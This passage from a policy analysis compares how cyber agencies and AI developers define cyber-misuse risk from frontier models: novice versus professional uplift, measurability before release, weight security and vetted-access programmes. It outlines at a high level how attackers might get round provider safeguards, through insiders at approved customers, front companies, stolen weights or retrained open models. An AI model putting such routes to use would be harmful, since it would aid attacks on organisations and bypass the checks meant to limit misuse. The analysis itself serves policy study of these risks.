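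The NCSC has therefore raised its assessment of the threat from criminals using AI. In 2024 it expected organised gangs to gain mostly in reconnaissance, phishing and data theft, with minimal uplift in tools. It now expects criminals to use AI-powered malware in attacks on the country's most important systems.

The NCSC has also paid increasing attention to the victims. In 2025 it predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that do not. In the 2026 review it blamed old equipment and missing basic protections, and found that AI made attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper", according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The trade association techUK notes in *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had enabled a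 new class of attack.

That finding is good evidence that AI has mostly made familiar methods faster, but it does not rule out novice uplift. Breaking in through an unpatched server is an old kind of attack, but it is a new ability for a novice who could not do it before. The NCSC's emphasis on neglected systems is also a reason to worry about novices, because an attacker who can break into only those systems has plenty of targets if they make up a large share of the country's systems.

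### Wording in other official documents

AISI set out its concerns in its 2024 approach to evaluations. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), guidance on a type of model that an October 2023 executive order had defined. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. About 30 governments back the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

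| Source | Wording on cyber | Attacker in view |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Whether models "meaningfully lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm | Attackers in general |
| US executive order, the source of NIST's term | "Enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | None |
| CAISI | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | None |
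| EU code | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or greatly raising the damage that offensive operations can do | Anyone malicious, at any level of skill |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Criminal groups and "state-associated attackers" already use AI in their operations | Criminals and states |

AISI's phrase fits novices better than professionals, who have few barriers left to lower. But AISI has looked at both groups. It commissioned the RAND trial, which Aguirre and colleagues say was meant partly to measure uplift for participants "in different skill tiers". Most of AISI's other cyber tests have no human participants and so don't represent any particular attacker.

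The American order specified the model's capabilities and a "wide range of potential targets", but not who would use the model. In its draft, NIST asks developers to write threat profiles describing who might misuse a model and how, so the developer must choose the attacker. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, five days after NIST released its second draft.

CAISI evaluates models with a different adversary in mind. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones and found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. This comparison ranks models, and by extension countries, but does not estimate what a criminal or a spy could do with either model.

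The EU code comes closest to covering both subjects of this report. It covers models that either lower barriers to entry, which amounts to novice uplift, or increase the impact of offensive operations, which includes helping people who already run them. The code limits both to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", so the model that helped a beginner break into an accounting firm would probably fall outside it. A ransomware gang's move from five victims a month to twenty-five might count, because the code gives "attack scaling" as an example of how the impact could grow.

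OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats both parts of the definition almost word for word but applies it more narrowly. Its tiers measure only substantial uplift for "small organizations" and, at Tier 3, what the model can do alone. The definition also includes greater impact for a large, established attacker, which has no tier of its own.

The International AI Safety Report could easily name criminals and states because it describes what attackers already do. It sets no threshold, so it did not have to specify which attacker's gain should delay a release.

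### A template from biology

One possible reason definitions mention low-skilled attackers is that their writers borrowed the idea from biological weapons, where concern about amateurs using chatbots came first. The wording gives some support for this. The EU code uses the phrase "barriers to entry for malicious actors" for both cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as does OpenAI's governance framework. AISI also used one statement about lower barriers for both fields.

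The cyber definitions borrow from the biology text but leave out its reference to novices, so they are not simple copies. The American executive order was concerned with models that lowered barriers for "non-experts" seeking weapons of mass destruction, but its next clause, on cyber operations, did not mention non-experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update of the policy that Google DeepMind began in 2024, makes the same distinction between its biology and cyber thresholds, as does OpenAI's policy.

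No developer or government says it borrowed its cyber wording from biology, so that link is an inference. Borrowing between companies is documented, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The strongest example of a biology-style cyber threshold is in DeepMind's first framework, which described an amateur disrupting national infrastructure, but DeepMind abandoned that wording within a year. The biology template probably explains the shared vocabulary of uplift and barriers, but it cannot explain why most developers left the novice out.

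### What developers can measure before release

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets five criteria for the risks it tracks closely. The harm must be severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It must also be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path to it from the model's ability, and measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for it.

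The demand for measurement has affected which risks OpenAI tracks closely. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its closely tracked list to a list of research topics, explaining that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The same problem affects any attempt to measure uplift to a top intelligence agency, whose methods are secret and whose staff will not volunteer for a trial, though OpenAI has not drawn this comparison.

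Speed also matters. OpenAI wrote that it needed evaluations that could keep up with its more frequent model releases. By the time the RAND trial's results appeared, the models it used were no longer the best available. Automated tests of a model alone take hours or days, and OpenAI runs them on every model its framework covers. It reserves slower work, including studies by outside experts, for deeper investigations.

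Developers that test models without human participants tend to set thresholds that don't mention attackers. A developer can check whether a model exploits zero-days unaided, but would find it much harder to check whether the model makes a ransomware gang five times as productive. This is probably the best explanation of why OpenAI's and Meta's cyber thresholds describe automation. It is still an inference, because OpenAI gave a different reason for dropping its Low and Medium levels, which removed its only measure of how much a model speeds up professionals. It said the levels "were not operationally involved" in its work.

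The explanation does not fully account for biology. OpenAI also tests biological abilities largely by automated means, with questions about stages such as acquiring and releasing a pathogen, yet it names the novice in that threshold. A developer can therefore name an attacker without running tests with such a person, but it must infer from what the model does what that person could do with it. It may be more confident in that inference in biology than in cybersecurity.

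The requirement that harm be net new applies more readily to novices, but it does not exclude professionals. If AI let an amateur black out a city, the harm would be new because no amateur could do that before. A blackout by a state team would usually fail the test, since such teams have cut off power before. It would pass if AI let the team black out ten cities at once or do it for a hundredth of the cost, because the criterion counts scale and cost. OpenAI's rule therefore allows the company to track throughput uplift, provided that the total harm is severe.

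OpenAI tries to measure the most that a capable attacker could get out of a model, so its testers use the strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best supporting software available. A beginner with an ordinary account has none of these advantages unless somebody supplies them, and might therefore get much less out of the same model than the test score implies. A professional who can defeat the safeguards might come close to that score.

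### Which attackers a provider can stop

A developer can refuse requests, close accounts and sell only to people it trusts, but these measures don't affect somebody who runs a different model. The NCSC expected in 2025 that some skilled attackers would build their own "sovereign AI systems" to find flaws. ITPro reports that by November 2026 the NCSC had observed Russian attackers adapting and retraining open-source models instead of building models from scratch.

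A provider that ranks attackers by preventable harm may order them differently from an agency that ranks them by total harm. In the earlier invented example, a model adds $49.5 million a year to the damage by amateurs and $100 million to the damage by a state group. If safeguards stop 90 per cent of the amateurs' extra damage and 20 per cent of the state group's, they prevent about $45 million of damage by the amateurs and $20 million by the state group, even though the state group is the larger threat.

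Developers have not given this as the reason their thresholds leave out state groups. The Frontier Model Forum suggested instead that such groups may gain less at first and may respect international norms. State groups are also not entirely beyond a provider's reach, since GTG-1002 chose Claude and lost its accounts. Openly released models weaken the argument too, because once a sufficiently capable one is available, a provider cannot stop novices either.

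Google has published the clearest reasoning about the theft of model weights. For each dangerous ability, it recommends a security level for the weights based on RAND's scale, where level 3 is meant to stop the criminal syndicates and insiders of OC3. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for both its biology and cyber thresholds, which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It gives quite different reasons for biology and cyber.

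Google argues that in biology, the people who would gain most from a model are poorly resourced and so unlikely to be able to steal it. In cyber, the people who want the model could also be able to steal it. Google concedes that a model that greatly assists attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but concludes that higher security is "likely not warranted" because defenders could respond to a theft with automated defence, society could adapt, and higher security would slow innovation.

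This is a documented decision to accept some risk from states, and it rests on an assumption that the NCSC's work calls into question. Automated defence helps only those who have it, and in 2025 the NCSC saw just a "remote chance" that everybody would have access to AI for defence by 2027. It expected many systems to fall behind. A state could also steal a model without anyone noticing, and then nobody would know there was anything to adapt to.

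In Google's defence, the recommended level is a minimum for the whole industry, and Google says its actual security may often be higher. Strict security at one company would also achieve little if a state could steal an equally good model from a competitor. Google recommends the much more demanding security level 4 for models that could fully automate its own AI research, so it evidently takes model theft seriously but considers cyber abilities a smaller reason to prevent it.

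### Vetted access

The customers that developers accept are some of the best evidence of whom they fear. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and aims to secure important software. Participants include large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used code. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved defenders models with fewer restrictions on cyber work, and OpenAI initially released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers.

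OpenAI's framework had already listed such schemes, which it calls "trust-based access", among its possible safeguards. They rest on the claim that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that risks severe harm. OpenAI does not mention how skilled those people are.

Developers seem to fear skilled attackers in practice, even where their thresholds do not mention them. If they feared only novice uplift, they could give the model to anyone who passed a hard hacking exam, since such people could already attack without it. But a brilliant hacker with a criminal record would presumably fail their vetting, while a bank's security team with modest abilities might pass. This vetting makes sense only if an expert with the model is more dangerous than an expert without it. Developers also offer these models to defenders on the ground that AI makes professionals much more effective, which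 is probably true of malicious professionals too.

This is an inference from how the schemes work, and restricted release has other benefits for developers. It gives important customers early access and earns the developer a reputation for responsibility. A developer may also want to see how a powerful model behaves with a few users before selling it to millions.

Vetting should work well against the novice, who has no company to apply through, and against most criminals. It is weaker against states. One of North Korea's undercover IT workers could get a job at an approved company and give the state access to the model without breaking through any technical defence. A state can also hack an approved customer or use a front company. Developers can limit the damage by monitoring what approved customers do, another safeguard OpenAI lists.

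### Agencies that watch attackers and companies that answer for products

The NCSC responds to cyber incidents, and states are involved in many of the most serious ones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, told RUSI, a London defence think tank, that it had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC believed about 75 per cent of these had links to states. In April Horne had said that most of the most serious incidents came "directly or indirectly" from states, while ransomware remained the most common risk to organisations (Daily Maverick, 2026).

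These figures describe the cases that reach a national agency. A small firm that loses its customer list to a teenager may call its IT supplier, the police or nobody. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026 and gave support in 337 cases. It rated 80 as nationally significant, although Horne said in April that there were about four such incidents a week, which would be more than 200 a year. Whatever explains the difference, the agency's view of which attackers matter depends on which incidents it counts.

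An agency of this kind can also name attackers without running a trial. As a documented part of its job, the NCSC combines classified intelligence with information from industry, academic work and public sources, and expresses its judgements as probabilities. Its job probably also explains the attention it pays to states. This is a strong inference, because the agency tracks particular foreign groups all year and has to tell ministers what they will do next.

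A developer is responsible for its own product, so it wants to know what its model adds. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other company's. Google similarly considers whether models already on the market are as capable and less well protected. The NCSC makes no such allowance, because a hospital suffers the same loss whichever model helped the attacker.

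How an organization describes attackers seems to depend more on its job than on whether it is public or private. AISI, CAISI and the EU deal with models and the companies that make them, and their wording is close to that of the developers. They describe attackers in general terms or don't mention them. The NCSC, also a government body, deals with attackers and sorts them into classes.

New Zealand's agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, is a partial exception. Its guidance, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), refers only to "malicious actors", who can exploit newly found flaws "at a greater speed and scale than before". This agency also monitors attackers, but the document is brief advice for senior managers and network defenders, who need to fix the same flaws whoever the attacker is. The British agency is also less precise when it addresses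 a general audience. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review that the spread of advanced intrusion tools was lowering the barrier to entry for "criminals and states alike", which implies that governments can be beginners too.

Government agencies and AI companies also measure uplift against different baselines. The NCSC compared the next two years with the present. OpenAI's criterion for new risks uses a baseline of tools such as those available in 2021, and Google's thresholds use a world without generative AI. But Google also considers what other companies' models can already do when it decides whether a release is acceptable.

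Suppose five companies release equally capable models in the same month, and criminal gangs use them to carry out twice as many attacks. Each company could argue that its own release adds almost nothing, since the gangs could have used any of the other four. The NCSC would count twice as many attacks, and it has no power to stop any of the releases.
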